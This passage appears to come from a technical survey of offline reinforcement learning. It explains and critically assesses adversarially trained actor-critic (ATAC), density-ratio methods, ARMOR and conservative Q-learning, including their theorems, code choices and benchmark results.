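Completeness is the hardest of these assumptions to defend, since enlarging the function class can break it. But Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that realizability and good coverage are not enough for efficient offline learning. It needs either stricter coverage conditions or a function class that meets stronger conditions than supervised learning requires. They attribute this to "over-coverage", in which a dataset covers the relevant policies but still misleads the learner because it also contains states that those policies rarely or never reach. For linear functions, the gap between online and offline performance may be arbitrarily large, even with a fixed number of features. More pessimism cannot solve this problem, because it occurs even when the data cover the policy in question.

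The problem arises even with two candidate functions, one of which is the true $Q^\pi$. To estimate their Bellman errors, the second regression needs their backups, but the class contains only the candidates themselves. Jiang and Xie describe a workaround that groups state-action pairs together when each candidate assigns them nearly the same value. With values between 0 and 10 and a grid of 0.1, there are at most about 10,000 groups, however many states there are, and regression on these groups can identify the right candidate. However, the method requires a stricter coverage condition, which is stated in terms of an artificial decision process built from the groups.

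Density ratios offer another escape. If $w^\pi = d^\pi/d^D$ is the ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution, the error in any function's estimate of the policy's value is

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[w^\pi(s,a)\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over recorded transitions. Nothing in this expression is squared, so label noise cancels and one next state per transition is enough. The learner does not know $w^\pi$, but it can search for it in a second class of functions $\mathcal{W}$.

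*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses this idea to look for the optimal policy without evaluating any others. It starts from the formulation of an MDP as a linear program, which leads to

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\,\min_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[v(s_0)] + \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\big(r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)\big)\big].$$

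Here $v$ is the optimal value of each state and $w$ is the optimal policy's density ratio. As Jiang and Xie summarize the result, it is roughly enough that $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{W}$ contain these two functions and that the data cover the optimal policy. The method needs neither completeness nor a class that contains the Q-function of every candidate policy. But the problem can have degenerate solutions when the learner searches restricted function classes, and ruling them out takes strong regularization. The number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Later methods with better rates often need additional assumptions. One of them adds density ratios to the version-space rule and recovers that rule's $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but it again requires a class that contains the true Q-function of every policy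 in $\Pi$.

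## Adversarially trained actor-critic

Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI) came with a guarantee but no experiments. Its deep-learning successor, adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), was introduced in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022). It is probably the clearest attempt in offline RL to turn a theorem about pessimism into working code. ATAC's critic minimizes the policy's advantage over the behaviour policy, rather than the policy's value as in PSPI. This objective is called relative pessimism. Unlike PSPI, ATAC guarantees that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy, whatever the degree of pessimism.

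### The game

Write $\mu$ for the behaviour policy. At every recorded state, ATAC compares the value of the policy's action with the value of the recorded action:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big].$$

With $\mathcal{E}(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]$ for the mean squared Bellman error, the learned policy solves

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\, \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^\pi), \qquad f^\pi = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\, \mathcal{L}(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f).$$

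This is a Stackelberg game. The leader (the actor) commits to a policy, and the follower (the critic) responds with the function that makes this policy look worst relative to the recorded actions. The coefficient $\beta \ge 0$ weights the Bellman error in the critic's loss. A larger $\beta$ ties the critic more closely to the data and so means less pessimism, whereas larger multipliers in pessimistic value iteration and the ensemble methods mean more.

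### No worse than the behaviour policy

The proof starts from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma:

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big] = \mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi).$$

If the function class contains $Q^\pi$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi) &= \mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,Q^\pi) && \text{because } Q^\pi \text{ has no Bellman error}\\
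&\ge \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f^\pi) && \text{because } f^\pi \text{ is the minimizer}\\
&\ge \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^\pi) && \text{because a squared error is never negative.}
\end{aligned}$$

A policy's score is therefore a lower bound on its true advantage over $\mu$, scaled by $1-\gamma$. The behaviour policy scores 0 under every $f$, since the recorded actions are its own. If $\mu$ is in $\Pi$, the highest-scoring policy scores at least 0, so $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\mu)$.

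The argument holds for every $\beta \ge 0$, assuming realizability for the policies in $\Pi$ and that $\Pi$ contains the behaviour policy. It does not require Bellman completeness or any coverage beyond the behaviour policy's own. Cheng and colleagues call the property robust policy improvement, although it guarantees only that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy.

A two-armed bandit illustrates the effect of $\beta$. Suppose arm A always gives reward 1, arm B always gives reward 0, the behaviour policy chooses each arm half the time, and the dataset is unlimited. The table gives the exact solutions of ATAC's game and of the same game with absolute pessimism, in which the critic minimizes the policy's own value and the actor maximizes it.

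| $\beta$ | Chance of playing A, relative pessimism | Chance of playing A, absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | undetermined, since every policy scores 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% |

With absolute pessimism and $\beta = 0.5$, the learner does worse than the policy that produced the log. Its critic assigns a low value to whichever arm the policy relies on, so the policy shifts some probability to an arm known to be worthless. The table describes the objectives and not the output of an algorithm that updates the actor against a temporarily fixed critic, which settles at different probabilities.

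At $\beta=0$ the critic ignores rewards and transitions. Whenever the policy favours some action more than $\mu$ does, the critic can assign that action a low value and the others a high one, which makes the score negative. If the function class is rich enough, the policy can avoid a negative score only by copying $\mu$, so ATAC becomes a form of imitation learning. Cheng and colleagues compare this case to a Wasserstein GAN, which trains an image generator against a critic network that is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones. Raising $\beta$ makes the critic take rewards into account again.

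### Rates with finite data

The theoretical algorithm is PSPI with the new objective for the critic and any no-regret update for the actor, meaning one whose average shortfall against any fixed policy vanishes over many rounds. Its output $\bar\pi$ is again a mixture of all the policies. With $\beta$ of order $n^{2/3}$ and Bellman completeness, its loss against a covered comparator is, apart from the optimization error, at most of order

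$$\frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $C$ is a refined coverage coefficient for the comparator. PSPI's general rate is $n^{-1/5}$. The improvement owes nothing to relative pessimism. Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed policy class, whereas PSPI's class grows with every round, and they note that ATAC with PSPI's class would have PSPI's rate. They also assume that a no-regret update exists for the fixed class, and know of a provably efficient one only for linear functions with softmax policies.

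Against the behaviour policy the bound is different:

$$J(\mu)-J(\bar\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\beta\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\,n},$$

again apart from the optimization error. This vanishes whenever $\beta$ grows more slowly than $n$, and it shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ if $\beta$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$. It doesn't depend on the accuracy of the critic, because the Bellman errors on the comparator's path and on the data cancel when the comparator produced the data.

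The $n^{-1/3}$ rate against other comparators is not just a loose analysis. Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem in which ATAC, at the recommended $\beta$, loses at least that much with constant probability. They blame the squared Bellman error and replace it with

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|.$$

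Label noise cancels in this average, as in other density-ratio methods. The resulting algorithm, A-Crab, achieves an $n^{-1/2}$ rate with $\beta=2$ and without assuming completeness, if $\mathcal{W}$ contains the comparator's density ratio.

The deep version of A-Crab gives up part of this. It lets $w$ take any value between 0 and a cap at each transition, so the weights can pick out the noise in individual labels. It also keeps ATAC's squared error as a second term, because the combination performed better. On three D4RL datasets, Zhu and colleagues report higher and steadier returns than a lightweight ATAC over eight seeds, after tuning the cap over eight values for each dataset.

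### From the theorem to the code

ATAC's own code departs from its theory at every step:

| Theory | Code |
|---|---|
| The critic solves its minimization in every round | Two critics take one gradient step per minibatch, with a step size 1,000 times the actor's |
| A second regression removes label noise from the Bellman error | A "double-Q residual" loss with no second regression |
| The actor makes no-regret updates | Adam, a standard gradient optimizer, trains a Gaussian policy network |
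| The output is a mixture of all policies | The output is the last policy, or the best of nine checkpoints |
| $\beta$ is of order $n^{2/3}$ | Tests in the simulator determine $\beta$ for each dataset |

The critic's step size is 0.0005 and the actor's is 0.0000005, to approximate a game in which the critic responds to the actor. Because the actor barely moves while the critic adapts, the critic can stay close to its best response. Cheng and colleagues chose these values without using the simulator, by running ATAC at $\beta=0$ on two hopper datasets and measuring how well it imitated the data. Adam is not guaranteed to be a no-regret algorithm for neural networks, so they rely on its record in earlier work.

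The Bellman loss mixes two older ideas:

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma \bar f_{\min}(s',\pi)\big)^2\big].$$

The first term is the residual loss, which trains the values on both sides of the Bellman equation at once. The second is ordinary bootstrapping, where $\bar f_{\min}$ is the lower of the values given by slowly updated copies of the two critics. On hopper-medium-replay, bootstrapping alone ($w=1$) made the error diverge, while the residual loss alone ($w=0$) was stable but gave poor policies. Cheng and colleagues used $w=0.5$ throughout.

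Half of this loss is the naive squared difference, which converges to wrong values when outcomes are random. This bias does little harm on the D4RL robots, which move almost deterministically, but it would matter in medicine or advertising, where outcomes are more random.

Two smaller choices help stabilize training at the imitation end of the range. The code limits the size of the critics' weights because training was unreliable at some values of $\beta$ without this limit. It also updates the actor using only one of the two critics, because using the lower of their two values, as soft actor-critic does, made the actor oscillate between them when $\beta$ was small.

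### Results on D4RL

Each run had 100 epochs of imitation followed by 900 epochs of ATAC, with 2,000 updates per epoch. Cheng and colleagues tried $\beta = 0$ and a range of powers of 4, ran ten seeds for each value, and kept the best value for each dataset. They also built the first deep version of PSPI by replacing $\mathcal{L}(\pi,f)$ in the critic's loss with $f(s_0,\pi)$, the value at the initial state. The table shows median scores for ATAC and PSPI after the last update. The scores for CQL and IQL come from earlier publications.

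| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Deep PSPI | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 66.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 | 48.6 | 94.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 73.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.0 | 91.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 | 86.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | – |
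| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | 71.5 |
| relocate-human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

ATAC's most striking gain, 102.5 against 48.6 for CQL on hopper-medium-replay, is probably overstated. Cheng and colleagues list the same CQL scores in a second comparison, on an older version of the datasets, where ATAC scored only 29.5 on this task. The older hopper data contain a known bug, but on the eight older datasets for the other two robots, ATAC averages 51.8 and CQL 50.2. On the newer hopper-medium-replay data, IQL scores 94.7, much closer to ATAC's score. The results show that an algorithm derived from a theorem can compete with the best heuristic methods of its time, but they don't establish a large lead.

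The comparison with deep PSPI is better controlled, because only the pessimistic term differs and both algorithms ran on the same data. Across the nine robot datasets without expert data, ATAC averages 55.5 and deep PSPI 54.1. On the three medium-expert datasets, ATAC averages 107.0 and deep PSPI 63.7. Relative pessimism therefore helped mainly where the behaviour policy was already good, as expected of a method that uses that policy as a reference point. Consistent with this, the selected values of $\beta$ tended to be smaller on datasets with expert trajectories, where there is less to learn from the rewards.

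Cheng and colleagues attribute ATAC's failure on halfcheetah-random to their fixed learning rates, with which it did not converge. On the eight "human" and "cloned" datasets, ATAC fell short of the behaviour policy even with the best $\beta$. The human datasets record people controlling a simulated hand, and the cloned datasets add data from policies that imitate them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' actions depended on more than the current state, in which case no policy in $\Pi$ can reproduce them and the guarantee doesn't apply. Every other algorithm in their comparison also failed to match the demonstrators.

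### How far the promise about $\beta$ holds

For hopper, Cheng and colleagues plotted performance against $\beta$. In the panel with the sharpest contrast, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for $\beta$ from about 0.01 to 10, while deep PSPI beat it only in a narrow range. ATAC fell below the behaviour policy only at very large $\beta$, where the finite-sample bound also weakens.

These curves show the best of nine checkpoints, selected by testing. A harsher summary pools all values of $\beta$, all seeds and every stage of training after the first 100 epochs. On hopper-medium, at least 90% of the pooled policies beat the behaviour policy. On hopper-medium-replay, about 30% of the policies fell short of the behaviour policy's return by 90% or more. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the pool includes unfinished training and unsuitable values of $\beta$, and the theorem concerns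 a mixture of policies and an exact critic. But someone who deploys a single late policy without testing it can't count on the guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues defend their tuning by arguing that a user could start at $\beta=0$ and raise it until performance drops, without ever deploying a policy much worse than the current one. This procedure is sensible for a firm that can run a few trials. The published scores come from a more generous procedure, which searches the whole grid and uses the simulator to choose the best setting.

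### Frozen targets

Jiang and Xie, who both worked on ATAC, object that its practical version still updates values by bootstrapping, so its theoretical guarantee no longer holds. Dynamic programming fits the values of later steps first and then holds them fixed, so pessimism about the start of an episode cannot easily affect the later values.

In the two-room example, suppose the frozen copy gives staying in the right-hand room a value of 8 under the policy that always goes right. The label for going right from the left room is then $1+0.9\times 8=8.2$. A critic trained to give a low value at the start can go below 8.2 only by fitting this label badly, and the 8 that makes the label high does not change. In the exact minimization, both values would fall together.

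ATAC suffers less from this than deep PSPI. Its pessimistic term compares actions at every recorded state, including the right-hand room, so it lowers the 8 directly. The residual half of its loss also changes next-state values instead of freezing them, but no theorem covers the combination.

### The problem of separate policy networks

PSPI's state-by-state update has to store every past critic and, in general, sum over all actions, so practical algorithms train a separate policy network instead. Because this network shares parameters across states, an update that improves the policy in one state may make it worse in another. To weigh these changes against each other, the learner would need to know how often the comparator policy visits each state. In 2025, Jiang and Xie described handling separate policy classes efficiently as an open problem.

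The difficulty remains even with good coverage. Suppose a clinic's policy has a single parameter, the probability of giving treatment 1 to any patient. Treatment 1 is worth 1 to type X patients and 0 to type Y patients, and treatment 2 is the reverse. The records contain both types and both treatments in equal numbers. The clinic should always give treatment 1 if 90% of future patients are type X, and always treatment 2 if 90% are type Y. The records are the same in both cases, so a learner that uses only the records must do at least 0.4 per patient worse than the best policy in one of them.

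Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, call this contextual coupling and prove a general version. They show that every "local" update rule, meaning one that uses only statistics under the data distribution, has constant average regret on one of two contextual bandits, even with unlimited data, exact critics and a covered comparator. ATAC's actor follows a local gradient. The hard case does not affect ATAC's comparison with the behaviour policy, because that policy has the same state distribution as the data.

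Theoretical guarantees can be recovered if the actor and critic are compatible. Let $A_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)-f_k(s,\pi_k)$ be the critic's estimate of how much better an action is than the current policy. A small parameter step in direction $v$ changes the log-probability of that action by approximately the step size times $v^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$. Li and colleagues choose $v$ by fitting this inner product to $A_k(s,a)$ with least squares on the data. Because squared errors can't cancel between states, a small error on the data implies a small error under the comparator policy when coverage is good. The remaining mismatch adds a bias of order $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $\epsilon$ is the mean squared mismatch. The bias is zero for linear critics and softmax policies that share the same features.

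The second method controls the average mismatch under the worst allowed reweighting of the data. It works with a poorer fit between actor and critic but requires a reasonably tight estimate of $C$. When the comparator produced the data, the method reduces to a form of imitation, much as ATAC does at $\beta=0$. The analysis covers stochastic policies with explicit probabilities, such as Gaussian ones, but the deterministic and diffusion cases remain open.

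### An adversarial model in place of the critic

Relative pessimism also works with a reference policy that did not collect the data. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces ARMOR, which plays the game against a model $M$ of the rewards and transitions:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\big(J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ contains every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. The reference policy scores 0 under all of them, so if the set includes the true environment, the learned policy is no worse than the reference, even where the data don't cover the reference policy. Suppose the data contain only a path to a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy goes the other way, to a reward of 1 that the data don't include. Some model in the set contains that reward, and in that model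 the learner can match the reference policy only by copying it.

For a suitable $\alpha$, the exact version also does at least as well as any other policy, up to an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, provided the data cover both that policy and the reference. The deep version trains a single model network together with the critics. With a reference policy cloned from the data, it averages 87.6 on the nine D4RL robot datasets that exclude random data, compared with 88.0 for ATAC.

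A second experiment used a reference policy cloned from expert data, whose actions were missing from the 14 training datasets. ARMOR was never clearly worse than this reference and was clearly better on five datasets. The learner added a correction to the reference's action, which makes it easier to stay close to the reference. The guarantee also depends on training the adversarial model close to the true minimum. Otherwise, a policy's apparent advantage is no longer a lower bound, and the learned policy can end up worse than the reference.

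## Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) gets its pessimism from one extra term in the critic's regression loss, rather than from a game between two networks as ATAC does. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) added this term to SAC in only about 20 lines of code, and CQL became one of the most common baselines in offline RL. When Q-values are stored in a table, CQL's penalty has an exact formula, which depends on how often the behaviour policy takes each action but not on the amount of data.

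### Three versions of the loss

Let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy, $\pi$ the policy that the critic evaluates, and $\nu(a\mid s)$ a distribution over the actions whose values should fall. Every transition has the usual label $y = r + \gamma Q_{\text{old}}(s',\pi)$, where $Q_{\text{old}}$ comes from the previous round. The simplest CQL loss pushes values down under $\nu$:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

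The weight $\alpha \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because this version can also lower the values of good recorded actions, the second version adds a term that pushes values up on the data:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The code needs a rule for choosing $\nu$. It uses the distribution that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for entropy so that $\nu$ does not settle on a single action. The solution is $\nu(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, which turns the loss into

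$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The log-sum-exp is a smooth maximum, so for two actions with values 5 and 0 it is about 5.007. The loss therefore pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current values. When actions are continuous, the code estimates the sum in each state from ten uniformly random actions and ten sampled from the policy.

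### The penalty in a table

Suppose that every state and action has its own table entry, and let $\bar y(s,a)$ be the average label there. Setting the derivative of the second loss to zero gives

$$\alpha\big(\nu(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big) + \pi_b(a\mid s)\big(Q(s,a)-\bar y(s,a)\big) = 0.$$

With $\nu=\pi$, the solution is

$$Q(s,a) = \bar y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

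The value falls for actions that $\pi$ takes more often than the behaviour policy does, and rises for actions it takes less often. The first version of the loss lacks the $-1$, so no value rises.

The average fall under $\pi$ is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which later work also uses to regularize language models. The divergence is zero only if $\pi=\pi_b$. When averaged under the behaviour policy instead, the rises and falls always cancel.

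Take one state with two actions, $\pi_b=(0.9,\,0.1)$, $\pi=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $\alpha=0.5$:

| Version of the loss | First action | Second action | Average under $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the upward push | +0.22 | −2.00 | −0.89 |
| Without the upward push | −0.28 | −2.50 | −1.39 |

The chi-squared divergence is $0.16/0.9+0.16/0.1\approx 1.78$, and half of that is the 0.89 in the table. In a longer problem, these amounts accumulate through bootstrapping. If every state looked like this one and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the estimated value would be 89 below the true value.

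### The lower-bound theorems

Kumar and colleagues prove that for large enough $\alpha$ the penalty outweighs the sampling error. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of samples, $\hat\pi_b$ the action frequencies in the data, and $e = C R_{\max}/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{N}\big)$ the largest likely error of one backup, where $C$ depends on how noisy rewards and transitions are. Let $G=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ be the operator that adds up discounted amounts along the policy's path. Theorem 3.1 covers the first version of the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

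$$\hat Q^\pi \le Q^\pi - \alpha\,G\left[\frac{\nu}{\hat\pi_b}\right] + G[e].$$

Theorem 3.2 covers the second version with $\nu=\pi$, and bounds the value of each recorded state instead of each action:

$$\hat V^\pi \le V^\pi - \alpha\,G\big[\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_b)\big] + G[e].$$

The upward push is possible because the bound applies only to the average value. In the example, the first action's estimated value ends up 0.22 too high, but the policy's estimated value is still too low. Kumar and colleagues also show that the data distribution is the only choice for this push that preserves the lower bound for every policy.

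Both theorems apply to tabular Q-functions and require the penalized actions to lie within the support of the data, since otherwise the ratio's denominator would be zero. For simplicity, the derivation assumes that every action occurs at every recorded state. This excludes the unseen actions that cause the worst overestimation.

The $\alpha$ that Theorem 3.2 requires is roughly the largest sampling error divided by the smallest chi-squared divergence. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ as data accumulate but grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches $\pi_b$. When the two policies are equal, there is no penalty, and the estimate is as likely to be too high as an ordinary average is. Kumar and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for linear functions, and for neural networks under a linear approximation, in which $\alpha$ must also make up for the function class's inability to fit the labels.

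A further result shows what CQL optimizes. In a table, the policy with the highest CQL value maximizes

$$J_{\hat M}(\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{\hat M}}\big[\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_b)(s)\big],$$

where $\hat M$ is the decision process estimated from the counts in the data. This is ordinary planning with a charge for departing from the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues deduce that the result is not much worse than the behaviour policy, up to sampling error. Unlike the theorems for pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), theirs do not promise that CQL competes with every policy the data cover.

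CQL appeared in June 2020, about half a year before Jin and colleagues' analysis of PEVI, so it did not implement their theorem. Theory and practice influenced each other. Kumar and colleagues took their sampling-error argument from the theory of exploration. They also set the actor's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's because one of their theorems requires the policy to change slowly.

Theorists later returned to CQL itself. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a guarantee against the optimal policy that needs coverage of that policy only. It assumes Bellman completeness and a class that contains $Q^*$, and it changes the algorithm. The policy is KL-regularized, a second regression removes label noise, and the minimization treats both sides of the Bellman equation together instead of freezing the labels. If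 $\lambda$ is the weight on the Bellman error and $C$ the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{\lambda\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{C}{\lambda},$$

leaving out factors for the horizon and the strength of the KL term. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class for the second regression. Choosing $\lambda$ proportional to $\sqrt n$ makes the bound shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. The relative weight of the pessimistic term then also falls as $1/\sqrt n$, just as the threshold for $\alpha$ does in the original theorems.

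### Ten samples or ten thousand

With $\alpha$ fixed, the penalty does not depend on the size of the dataset. For the same two policies, the table compares the penalty with the Hoeffding half-width from the bandit rule at joint 95% confidence.

| Average deduction under $\pi$ | 10 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.99 | 0.03 |

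A penalty that never shrinks can lead to a wrong choice however much data there is. Suppose the rare action always gives a reward of 1 and the common one always gives 0. With unlimited data and $\alpha=0.5$, the log-sum-exp loss assigns the rare action a value of −0.37 and the common one 0.15, so a greedy policy picks the common action. The same happens for every $\alpha$ above 0.225. With 100 samples, the lower confidence bound is 0.53 for the rare action and −0.16 for the common one, so choosing the action with the higher bound gives the right answer.

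If the rewards were ten times as large, $\alpha=0.5$ would do no harm here, because the penalty does not scale with the rewards. A suitable $\alpha$ therefore depends on the units of reward, the size of the dataset and the behaviour policy.

Che describes the same gap in theoretical terms. Provable algorithms keep their pessimistic value estimates within a small region around the regression solution, whereas CQL's penalty can move its estimate much further from that solution than any plausible error would.

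Kumar and colleagues also describe a variant that accounts for sample size, though their experiments use the simpler loss. The variant multiplies the Bellman error by the number of transitions, which changes the penalty in a one-state problem to $\alpha(\pi-\pi_b)/N(s,a)$. This penalty disappears as data accumulate, but it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so $\alpha$ would have to grow with the dataset to preserve the lower bound.

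### Actions missing from the data

If an action never occurs in a recorded state, the squared error has no term for it. In a table, only the downward push then acts on the action's value, so the value keeps falling and neither version of the loss has a minimum. If $\nu$ is fixed, the value falls at a constant rate throughout training. Under the log-sum-exp loss, the push weakens as the action's share of $e^{Q}$ shrinks, so the value falls roughly with the logarithm of training time.

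CQL can still rank actions correctly. In the two-room problem, with data from the shuttling policy and a full table, fitted Q-learning failed when the empty entries started at 8. CQL pushes those entries below the recorded ones, the values of the recorded actions approach 5.26 and 4.74, and the learned policy shuttles. The empty entries eventually fall below 0, the lowest return possible in this problem, so they no longer estimate returns and serve only to keep the policy away from the unrecorded actions.

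CQL fails with the crude function class, which has one value per action. Lowering the value of "right" in the right-hand room also lowers it in the left room, where the data push it back up. A larger $\alpha$ brings the estimate for "right" down from 10 towards 5, but in the solution of the log-sum-exp loss it stays above the estimate for "left" for every $\alpha$, so the policy still always goes right.

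Deep networks lie between these extremes. A robot's actions are continuous, so the data almost never contain the exact action that the policy proposes, and the support condition fails nearly everywhere. The network's smoothness stops the values from falling indefinitely, because it ties the value of each unseen action to the values of recorded actions nearby. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of that case to future work.

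### The original experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the lower bound by comparing the values each critic predicted with the discounted returns its policy earned. The table gives predicted minus true value on three Hopper datasets. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the upward push | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
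| hopper-medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| hopper-medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| hopper-medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two forms of CQL underestimated the policy's value, and adding the term that raises the values of actions in the dataset brought the estimates much closer to the truth, as Theorem 3.2 suggests. The ensemble's enormous errors are consistent with An and colleagues' later finding that Hopper data without replay can need hundreds of critics. The comparison covers only one simulated robot and tests average values, not the values of individual actions.

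Better estimates mostly coincided with better policies. Removing the upward push lowered the average return on hopper-medium from 1,866 to 1,028, but on hopper-medium-expert it made almost no difference (3,628 against 3,610).

On data from a single policy, CQL did about as well as the best earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on data from a mixture of policies. With equal parts random and expert data, it scored 110.5 on Hopper and 91.1 on Walker2d, while no other method scored above 11.1 on Hopper or 2.7 on Walker2d. In the medium and large AntMaze tasks, only CQL reached the goal more than occasionally. All five baseline scores for walker2d-medium-expert are identical to those for walker2d-medium-replay, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error, and the comparisons with CQL on these two datasets are unreliable. CQL also did not always beat imitation. On pen-cloned,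 imitation scored 56.9 and the better CQL variant scored 40.3.

The Atari experiments used a version of CQL for discrete actions. With 1% of the experience of an online agent, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, against 384 for the best alternative. With 10% of the data, it still led on three of five games but lost on Seaquest and Asterix. Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4 for the 1% datasets and to 1 for the 10% datasets. They were adjusting by hand for the amount of data, which a confidence bound does automatically. Ten times as much data would shrink a confidence interval by a factor of 3.2.

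### Sensitivity to alpha

For the robots, Kumar and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ automatically during training. The user sets a threshold $\tau$ for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the recorded actions. $\alpha$ rises when the difference exceeds $\tau$ and falls towards zero when it is smaller. In the AntMaze tasks, adjusting $\alpha$ gave higher success rates than fixing it at 5, with 53% against 21% on medium-diverse and 15% against 2% on large-play.

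The budget then needs tuning. At $\tau=2$, $\alpha$ sometimes climbed into the millions and the values sank to around −1,000,000. At $\tau=10$, the values on several human-demonstration datasets diverged upwards past 1,000,000. Kumar and colleagues chose $\tau=10$ for the three standard robots and $\tau=5$ for the human demonstrations by looking at predicted values on the dataset, without running the policy, so an offline user could do the same. This check can reveal a diverging critic, but not which of two stable critics gives the better policy.

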